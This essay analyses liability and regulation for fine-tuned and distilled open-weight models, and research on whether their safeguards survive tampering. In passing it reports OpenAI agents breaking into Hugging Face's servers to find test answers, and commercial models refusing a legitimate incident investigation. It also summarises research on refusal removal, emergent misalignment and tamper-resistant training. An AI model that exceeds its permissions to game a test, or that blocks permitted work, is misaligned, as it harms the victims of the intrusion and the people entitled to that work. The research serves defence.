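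Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a provider under the AI Act by modifying a model should also count as a manufacturer under the Directive. This rule would be simple, but its effect would depend on the test for becoming a provider. Hardly any company that fine-tunes a model would be a manufacturer under the Commission's one-third threshold, while many would be under consequence scanning. The Commission's guidelines don't settle the question because they apply only to the AI Act.

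The Directive covers death, personal injury and damage to consumers' property or data, so a patient harmed by a wrong dose could claim under it. If a chatbot falsely accused someone of a crime, that person would have to rely on national law.

Hacker and Holweg would decide who should pay by comparing the modified model with the original. Suppose testers asked both models the same 1,000 dosing questions, and the base model gave 2 dangerous answers while the pharmacy assistant gave 60. This would be strong evidence that the fine-tuning caused the problem and that the chain should bear the cost. If the base model had given 58 dangerous answers, the case against the original developer would be much stronger. Both companies could be liable if the base model and the modification each contributed to the harm.

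Comparing a failed derivative with the original model could do much to protect a regulated service, because the provider could show customers and regulators that its own model did not share the fault. The provider would need a realistic set of test questions and an unaltered copy of the exact version the derivative was built from. Even a good result might not clear the provider completely. Hacker and Holweg note that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to guard against, or warn of, misuse that it should have foreseen. A developer that publishes weights may struggle to persuade a court that it never expected anyone to remove the safeguards.

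Companies may have further duties once someone reports a problem. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions if it knew about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent more. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply similar reasoning to companies that fine-tune generative models or make them publicly accessible.

An advantage of liability is that lawmakers need not predict every risk. But it takes effect only after someone has been hurt, and Williams and colleagues point out that victims have little information about how a model works, which makes negligence hard to prove. Contracts can also shift the cost. If the developer's terms require a downstream company to reimburse the developer for any claim, that company may pay for a fault it did not cause.

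### Open licences and distributors

The EU asks less of providers that release models under free and open-source licences. According to the European Commission, they don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All of these providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

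To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Licences that allow only research, or that require special permission above a certain number of users, do not qualify. The provider may prohibit uses that would seriously endanger public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate.

Prohibiting dangerous modifications may be more difficult, because the Commission expects the licence to let people alter the model freely. Williams and colleagues suggest forbidding users to remove a model's safeguards, but a developer that includes this term could lose the exemption. This conflict affects only models below the systemic-risk level, since other models do not qualify for the exemption.

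EU law places fewer duties on those who only distribute models. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, and the developer still counts as the provider. But distributors can become providers. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market and another company sells a product there that contains the model, that company takes over the provider's duties for the model. Hacker and Holweg also argue that a company should count as the provider if it puts its own name on someone else's general-purpose model. The pharmacy chain could avoid this by giving its assistant an invented name.

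Williams and colleagues leave duties for repositories to later research. This is a substantial gap in the case for downstream regulation, because a repository such as Hugging Face deals with far more modifiers than any regulator does, and it can ask them for information or remove their models.

### Bans on particular content

A compute threshold is useless against fake sexual images, one of the most familiar abuses of modified image models, and the EU has dealt with them separately. According to Mayer Brown, a new prohibition covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. Providers may not sell systems designed for this purpose, or other systems that lack reasonable safety measures to prevent it. They have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban also applies to people who use AI systems to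 create such material, whether as images, video or audio.

Someone who fine-tunes an image model for this purpose and sells it as an app would break the law even if the training took ten minutes. The law is less clear about someone who publishes only the weights, because the prohibition applies to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. A model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Williams and colleagues describe a British bill that would avoid this difficulty for child sexual abuse material by criminalising models optimised to create it.

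### American state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. But it places duties only on developers that have themselves used that much compute, or intend to. A company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with far less compute therefore appears to have no duties under the law.

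An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have dealt with derivatives more directly by requiring developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor derivatives of them caused catastrophic harm. A modifier would have counted as a developer only if it fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. That is 30% of the bill's main threshold of 10²⁶, so it would have excluded nearly all modifiers, much as the European rule does. The original developer would have remained responsible for derivatives below that level, which alarmed supporters of open models. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

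The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul and legislators later agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's, so this clause is more useful as an example of how a statute can deal with distillation than as a guide to current law.

### Burden and evasion

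Many of those who modify models are individuals or small companies, and opponents of downstream duties worry that these modifiers couldn't afford to comply. Some would give up, leaving the market to larger firms, and others would ignore the rules because they expected no one to check. Williams and colleagues take these concerns seriously, and add that modifiers may not know enough about the base model to assess it properly and that there may be too few experts to assess safety thoroughly for everyone.

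Counts of existing models support this objection. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by Epoch AI, a research organisation, of at least 201 models that used enough compute to meet the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model, and another 126 that possibly did. Wei and colleagues found 243,502 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. If a stricter rule covered 1% of those, regulators would have more than 2,400 additional models to supervise.

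Supporters reply that the law can spare small modifiers most of the burden. It could exempt people who work on weak models, require original developers to share what they know about their models, and ask modifiers only to update existing documents. This answer works well for the pharmacy chain, which could reasonably spend a few weeks testing an assistant that gives medical advice. It works less well for a hobbyist who publishes a dozen merged models in a weekend and has no idea how people will use them.

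Companies may also arrange their work to stay below a threshold. Williams and colleagues give the example of a developer that sets up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent isn't allowed to do. The Commission has partly dealt with this by treating work done on the original provider's behalf as part of the same model. Splitting the work between independent companies is harder to prevent. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, but the second company doesn't become a provider because it used less than a third of the original compute. According to Hacker and Holweg, the consultation draft would have treated the second company as a provider because its work first took the total over the threshold. The final guidelines contain no such rule.

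Distillation creates a similar problem. When the Commission measures a distilled model's compute, it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model that took 10²⁴ operations would normally qualify as a general-purpose model, and its maker would have the ordinary duties of a provider. But the law would not presume systemic risk, even if the model could do nearly everything a much larger one could. Hacker and Holweg would have the law presume that it had inherited the larger model's capabilities unless evidence showed otherwise. The Commission can also classify such a model as posing systemic risk, but it first has to discover what the model can do.

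People who remove safeguards on purpose are the most likely to evade these duties altogether. Someone who publishes a model without its safeguards under a false name, from a country with no such rules, is unlikely to register it. Supporters of downstream duties can fairly reply that regulation is still worthwhile if it makes legitimate companies more careful, since a pharmacy chain's customers are more likely to rely on its assistant than on an anonymous download. The chain also has a business to lose, and regulators can find it.

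## The case for open weights and wider preparedness

Legal duties are unlikely to stop anonymous modifiers who remove safeguards on purpose, and their work is easy to find. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a common label for models modified not to refuse requests. Supporters of a third approach conclude that nobody can contain the derivatives of a published model, and that trying to do so does more harm than good.

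Some people want open weights because a pharmacy chain, for example, can adapt such models cheaply, run them on its own computers and keep using them whatever happens to the developer. Others neither welcome nor oppose open weights, but they expect people to misuse them and want society to be ready. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, takes this second view. Its contributors think open weights benefit research but also pose unusual dangers. This year they made societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, a main area of safety research in its own right, because the growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention was not enough.

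The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows the risk of depending on a closed model. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the American government told Anthropic to shut out only non-Americans, but the company took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone because screening users was so complicated. A pharmacy chain whose assistant ran on Fable would have lost it, while one using a downloaded model could have carried on. Dawn also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. The order came too late to explain much of that fall, and rising prices probably mattered more.

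### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies responded on 24 July with an open letter to policymakers. The News' *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* counted 25 signatories at the launch and noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, and PPC Land soon counted 77 signatories. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter, puts the total at more than 270 by 3 August.

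The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that outsiders who can examine a model may find faults its developer missed. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation, which many developers use, from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models.

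Many of the letter's signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and that many backers of the letter want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. These interests make the number of signatures poor evidence for the argument, though the argument may still be right.

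Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He also said that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. Both accounts could be true, because a restriction can stop short of a ban.

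Amodei would rather keep powerful chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Amodei disagrees with the signatories mainly about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He doubts that it necessarily does, and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more.

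### An investigation that needed an open model

The signatories' best evidence comes from an attack on Hugging Face earlier that month. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's servers while looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, identify the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This meant giving a model the intruder's commands and attack code.

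Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers, so the credentials in the log never left Hugging Face's systems. With AI agents, they did in hours what would usually have taken days.

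Hugging Face distributes open models and signed the letter, so it has an interest in this story, but it also says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Tiered access might have prevented the refusals if the investigators had already qualified for it, but a company under attack can't wait for a provider to approve its application. *SEC536*, a page from the security training organisation SANS, advises companies to test a capable open-weight model before they need one.

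The attack also shows that keeping weights private doesn't make a model harmless, since the models that broke in included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI prototype. But Forlini reports that OpenAI could at least deactivate the prototype afterwards.

### What a derivative adds

If a criminal uses a stripped model to write a fraudulent email, the model may have made little difference, because plenty of other tools could have written one just as good. Defenders of open weights therefore want to judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what people could already do without it:

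marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend this comparison before every release of a highly capable open model. They work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and for Z.ai itself. In their view, a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are cheap and easy to obtain. Anthropic reasoned the same way when weaker models reproduced the Fable 5 exploit.

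Suppose that criminals make 100 attempts a year to break into pharmacies' networks and 10% succeed. A new derivative raises the success rate to 12%. If the number of attempts stays the same, the derivative adds two break-ins, although criminals may have used it in all twelve. But an easier method may also attract more criminals. If attempts double, the calculation becomes

(200 × 0.12) − (100 × 0.10) = 24 − 10 = 14 additional break-ins.

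The pharmacies can use the model too. If they find and repair enough flaws to halve the new success rate to 6%, there are 12 break-ins, and the derivative again adds two. These figures are invented, but they show why testing the model alone can't settle the argument between Amodei and the signatories. The result depends on how many people attack and how quickly their targets respond.

It also depends on what the model is compared with. Mythos already exists, but an attacker who can't get access to it gains a great deal from an open model of equal ability. The right baseline is what attackers can use, including whatever they can get from hosted models despite the safeguards. Comparing each release only with the one before it would also understate the total increase in risk. If ten releases each raised the risk by 5%, the total would rise by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Tse and colleagues warn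 of this cumulative effect and acknowledge that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives, so claims that a particular model adds little risk often have little evidence behind them.

The developer of an open model has to estimate the marginal risk of the model's worst likely derivative. Tse and colleagues want developers to test what a well-resourced team could make a model do by modifying its weights. Few people could modify the largest models, because this takes expensive computers and considerable expertise. But one capable team can publish its modified model, and people with much less skill can then use it.

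### What defenders can do with a few months

Open models add less risk while they remain well behind the closed models that defenders can use. Epoch AI estimates the general lag at about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute estimates it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. The lag can vary widely between tasks. The developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, says it beats some closed models at certain tasks, but The Decoder reports that it trails the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests.

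Defenders who use the best closed model to search for flaws during the lag will find many. Bengio and colleagues report that new models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Repairing them may take much longer than finding them. After a 1,000% increase, a software team that used to receive 100 reports would receive 1,100. If it could repair 100 a month, it would still have 700 left after four months. To finish in that time, it would need to repair 275 a month, and its customers would then have to install the updates.

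Preparedness requires faster repairs as well as better detection. Bengio and colleagues call quicker patching, particularly of critical infrastructure, a research priority. A team that can't repair everything should start with the flaws that would let an attacker do the most damage with the least effort.

Early access gives defenders more time. If vetted organisations receive a closed model two months before its general release, and open models catch up four months after that release, those organisations have six months to prepare. The Next Web notes that Project Glasswing offers such a head start.

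Developers of open models can do something similar. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it widened access and offered the model through an API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release like this briefly delays public access, and the developer can still change its mind if the partners find something alarming.

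### Preparing for misuse and accidents

Some defences work even if nobody knows whether an attacker used a hosted model or an anonymous derivative. Someone who has obtained instructions for making a dangerous virus may still need to order DNA from a commercial supplier. The supplier can compare the requested sequence with known dangerous ones, investigate any match and refuse to fill the order. But a buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't check, so Bengio and colleagues want screening to be global.

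Companies also need plans for attacks that succeed. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. The intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day. SANS recommends deception technology, such as fake credentials that no honest employee would use, because an intruder who tries one reveals the attack.

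The pharmacy chain faces a different danger, which is that its own assistant could give patients bad answers. The chain could decide in advance who may switch the assistant off, keep pharmacists available to take over, and store the assistant's answers long enough to find the patients affected. It could do all this without knowing whether its fine-tuning or the base model caused the mistake. A quick response might also prevent the suspension of the original developer's hosted service.

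If the chain then reported the failure, other companies with derivatives of the same base model could check their own, and the developer could test its hosted version. Bengio and colleagues recommend shared reporting of serious incidents, noting that competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. A shared system would be of little use here unless it reached the makers of derivatives, many of whom are anonymous or have no reason to take part.

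Preparedness also shifts the burden of managing risk from the developer to everyone else, and Tse and colleagues accept that open release does this to users and communities. Hugging Face had the staff and computers to run its own investigation with a large open model, but an independent pharmacy with two employees does not have those resources. For small organisations, the realistic defence is software that updates itself and suppliers that do the security work for them.

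### Harms that society cannot absorb

Pandemic deaths are permanent, whereas a company can restore a database after an attack. Amodei fears that sufficiently capable models may let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, a lag of four months would give defenders very little protection. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that frontier developers and government AI institutes also now treat a major attack of this kind as a credible concern.

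Hosting offers some protection even here. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported the accounts.

Defenders of open weights can reply that other developers will publish capable models anyway, and that thieves may steal closed ones. These are convincing reasons to screen DNA orders and prepare to make vaccines faster. But they do little to justify publishing a model that would make a pandemic more likely, because an attacker might otherwise have to wait months or years for an equally useful one.

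Tse and colleagues answer the objection better by making release depend on how well society has prepared. A developer would have to postpone publication if the danger exceeded the harm that society could absorb. They would judge the danger by the model's most dangerous capabilities, who might misuse them and in what settings. A model might be too dangerous to publish now but acceptable once DNA suppliers screened their orders properly. Tse and colleagues would also set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, since publication is irreversible. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data might let more models meet those limits.

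This answer means that some weights should stay closed, at least for a time. It also relies on developers to recognise the danger before release, when they have a commercial reason to publish and their tests are imperfect. The signatories of the July letter want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which makes sense for email fraud, where society can learn from early cases. But the first use of a pandemic weapon could kill millions. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing before release suits that danger better, but he accepts that it would work only if it were global and included China. Without such an agreement, a developer in a country that requires no tests could still publish a dangerous model, and people everywhere would have to deal with its derivatives.

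## Do safeguards survive changes to the weights?

When people download an open model, the developer's filters and monitoring don't reliably come with it. Any lasting protection for the model's derivatives therefore has to be in the weights and survive whatever changes people make to them.

In most models, that protection is refusal training. A developer first trains the model on trillions of words of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then trains it to decline dangerous requests. The second step leaves the knowledge in place. The pharmacy chain needs that knowledge, because its assistant must be able to warn a customer who is close to a fatal dose of a drug. Refusal training only makes the model withhold the size of a fatal dose from someone who plans to poison a relative.

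*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who compared the effect of such later training to a wrapper around the model's abilities. A little more training can remove the wrapper, and the abilities then return quickly. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites research suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Both explanations imply that refusals are much easier to lose than knowledge.

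### Accidental damage

The pharmacy chain doesn't want to weaken its assistant's safeguards. But its training examples all show a pharmacist helping someone, and none reward the model for refusing dangerous requests. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could undo safety training, and other researchers have since found the same. These were laboratory experiments, so they don't show how much the safeguards in published fine-tunes have weakened.

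Han and Takahashi measured this in late 2026 by comparing public fine-tunes of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with their originals on 15 sets of test questions, scored from 0 to 100. The table gives the average change in points, and a minus sign means the fine-tunes did worse.

| | Llama (8 models) | Qwen (4 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Resisting requests for cyber misuse | −4.8 | −2.3 |
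| Answering harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

The first Llama figure overstates the damage from fine-tuning because one of the eight models is the version from before the original's safety training, which scored 17.5 points below the original. Without that version, the average loss is about 3.1 points. Results varied widely, with one fine-tune losing 14.2 points and another gaining 6.2. A model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points, which is suspiciously little. Either the removal worked badly on such a small model or the tests missed much of its effect.

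On average, the Qwen fine-tunes resisted harmful requests about as well as before fine-tuning, but they refused many more harmless ones. A pharmacy assistant with this fault might refuse to tell a parent how much paracetamol is safe for a child, which could also hurt someone, although few people would call it a loss of safeguards. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages can't show how common lost safeguards or excessive refusals are across Hugging Face.

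Larger models are vulnerable too. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scored models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. The researchers searched for the training settings that did the most damage, so harmless fine-tuning by a typical company would probably do less damage than the 0.35 suggests.

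Accidental damage can also be partly repaired. Han and Takahashi compared the original model's internal responses to harmful and harmless prompts, and turned the difference into a small add-on that works with any fine-tune of that model. It raised the Llama fine-tunes' safety score by an average of 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it, with little effect on their ability or their willingness to answer harmless questions. The Qwen models also became safer, but with larger side effects. A developer could publish such an add-on with its weights, and the pharmacy chain could load it without repeating any training, but someone who wanted a model without safeguards would leave it off.

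### Narrow training with broad effects

Han and Takahashi also mention emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model sometimes gave violent or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the bad code mattered more than the code itself.

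Turner and colleagues later produced the same effect in much smaller open models, in one case by training them on bad medical advice. That is uncomfortably close to what the pharmacy chain is doing. If some of the chain's training examples contained reckless advice about doses, it might catch the problem when testing the assistant on dosing questions. It would be less likely to test what the assistant says to a customer who mentions being lonely or in debt.

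A model that has lost its refusals is dangerous mainly when someone asks it for harmful help, but emergent misalignment can harm a customer who didn't ask for any. The misalignment is also easy to miss, because most of the model's answers may still be normal and a test of refusals won't necessarily reveal it. Betley and colleagues produced it through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights closed doesn't prevent it. The experiments used training data chosen to cause the effect, so they provide little evidence of how often ordinary fine-tuning causes it.

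### Deliberate removal

A person can now remove a model's refusals cheaply, within minutes if the model is small, while keeping most of its abilities.

The number of such models has grown quickly. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, found more than 6,000 on Hugging Face under one common label, up from about 600 in 2024. In November, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counted more than 9,000 with the label in their names. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported a broader count by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, which in late September found more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards.

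The best-known estimate of downloads comes from the author of a tool for removing refusals. In May 2026 he told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times (The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). That is about 3,700 downloads per model. He has an interest in a high figure, and one person can download the same model many times, so the total gives only a rough idea of how many people use these models.

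Altered versions of popular models appear within three days of release, according to Tech Against Terrorism. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 on the organisation's test of whether models refuse to help terrorists, while an altered version scored about 3. Unaltered open-weight models did about as well as closed ones. These results support Toh and Jain's conclusion that tests of a base model reveal little about its derivatives.

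These figures are much weaker evidence about harm. Tech Against Terrorism measured whether models provide what someone asks for, not whether the person could carry out an attack with it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. Models that don't refuse also have legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of attacks. Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite objects to treating every altered model as harmful, and cites commercial models' refusal to help his company investigate the July intrusion.

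Hossain and colleagues tested whether any open model's safeguards resist removal. They subjected 21 models to nine kinds of tampering, some harmless in intent and some malicious, with many settings for each. For each model, they recorded the most harmful version that lost no more than a tenth of the original's score on a general knowledge test. All 21 models reached harmfulness scores above 0.74 out of 1. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. In preliminary tests of larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 or more and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, so size does not seem to make models more resistant.

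A model could lose some ability and still count, for example by falling from 45% to 40.5% on the knowledge test. Clumsier tampering did far more damage. When the researchers ignored the loss of ability, one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18%. But the risk of such damage offers little protection, because someone with the weights can keep trying and publish only the best result.

### Training models to resist tampering

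Some developers try to make refusals harder to remove, for example by simulating attacks during safety training. The developer repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning, checks how far the refusals have weakened, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. If this worked, removing the safeguards would take too much training to be worthwhile for an attacker.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences of this general kind to three models. Four barely reduced average harmfulness after malicious tampering, with results within 0.04 of the undefended models in the main comparisons. Two others cut the Llama models' scores on the knowledge test from 38–46% to 7–9%, and tampering still made those models harmful. The seventh, TAR, lowered one model's average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two.

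An earlier version of TAR, published by its developers, resisted tampering better. It reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's knowledge score from about 45% to about 18%. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few people would choose such a model for a pharmacy, and an attacker could easily download a better one.

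The defences did more against a weak attack, in which training was short and only 2% of the examples were harmful. One defence, tuned to this attack, cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but in other cases the improvement was modest. Such defences might help a company whose training data contains a few harmful examples, or a provider that limits how much its customers can change a hosted model. They would not stop someone who has the weights and is willing to train for longer.

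Defences against tampering also tend to do worse in independent tests than their developers report. Casper and colleagues observe that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each a small update to the weights. Independent testers have found that the best of these defences withstand only several hundred.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more promising defence is to stop the model from learning dangerous material. Removing refusals from such a model achieves less, because the attacker also has to teach it the missing material.

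O'Brien and colleagues tried filtering biology that could be relevant to weapons out of the training data. They searched the documents for a list of suspicious terms and sent any document with at least two of them to a small classifier. More than 90% of the documents didn't need to go to the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the total. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering.

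The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on harmless text, the filtered models didn't recover the missing knowledge, whereas a rival defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics quickly stopped working. Ordinary fine-tuning by a company like the pharmacy chain should therefore not accidentally restore what the developer left out.

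The hostile fine-tuning was still a small attack. It took about 17 hours on two powerful processors, or 34 processor-hours. If renting one costs $4 an hour, the total is

34 × $4 = $136.

The original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack, so an attacker could continue for much longer without coming near the EU's one-third compute threshold. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a short attack can probably afford a longer one. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. The research datasets and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous data might be harder to assemble. But they don't know how the effort spent on such data affects what the model learns, so getting good enough data could be easier than it seems.

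Filtering's biggest weakness is that a model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers, the models performed well. Adding the rival defence reduced this ability, but no combination they tested withstood hostile fine-tuning together with supplied information. This weakness matters more now that models routinely search the web. However, a person who can find the right passage may not need much help from a model to read it.

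OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss-120b was less encouraging. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. They compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but no such reduction in its biology data. After both models were trained to stop refusing requests, they did about equally well on biology. This suggests that partial filtering achieves little. It doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because a model trained on half of the papers about a virus may still learn most of the facts. Casper and colleagues add that developers publish too few details about their filters for anyone to compare the results precisely.

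Newer methods aim to remove less of the useful material and make the missing knowledge harder to restore. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that filters individual tokens, so a developer doesn't have to discard a long, otherwise harmless document because of one dangerous passage. According to *DETER* (2026), this method becomes more effective as models grow. DETER uses the dangerous material during the original training, but periodically updates the weights to suppress what the model would otherwise learn from it. This is meant to increase the amount of fine-tuning an attacker would later need to restore the knowledge.

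### Why biology suits filtering better than hacking

Filtering training data works best when dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. Much of the biology relevant to weapons seems to be like this. A model is unlikely to work out the details of a particular virus from unrelated text, and a developer can remove many papers on the subject without making the model worse at unrelated tasks.

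O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can prevent a model from learning specific facts but not from being willing to help with harm. They point to two studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. A model can produce an insult without any specialised knowledge, and it may need examples of abuse to recognise and reject it. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without dangerous knowledge might be too naive to notice a malicious request. That is a good reason to combine filtering with refusal training, but the naivety matters less if the model can't give the attacker useful help anyway.

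Hacking is hard to filter from training data because it relies heavily on ordinary programming. Suppose the pharmacy chain's website lets one customer read another's prescriptions. A programmer has to understand the flaw to repair it or to exploit it, and the knowledge she needs for either appears throughout documentation, textbooks and public code. A developer could remove collections of attack code, but a good programming model might still work out a similar attack. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove so much that the model would be of little use to programmers or defenders.

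Wallace and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. They trained gpt-oss on hacking exercises, and its performance on professional-level ones improved only slightly. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, struggling with software tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches. If general abilities are the main limit, a model may become better at hacking as its developer improves them for ordinary work. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive cybersecurity skills.

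### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't prevent tampering can still try to find out how dangerous a tampered model would be. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says a serious risk assessment should cover the changes a malicious person could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI therefore tried to create the most dangerous versions of gpt-oss it could.

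Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had considerable expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% without reducing its abilities. They then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser and another on hacking with access to software tools.

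The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, its average was similar to o3's and about 3 to 5 points above that of an existing open model, DeepSeek R1-0528. On the most realistic hacking tests, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the altered versions remained below the company's "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

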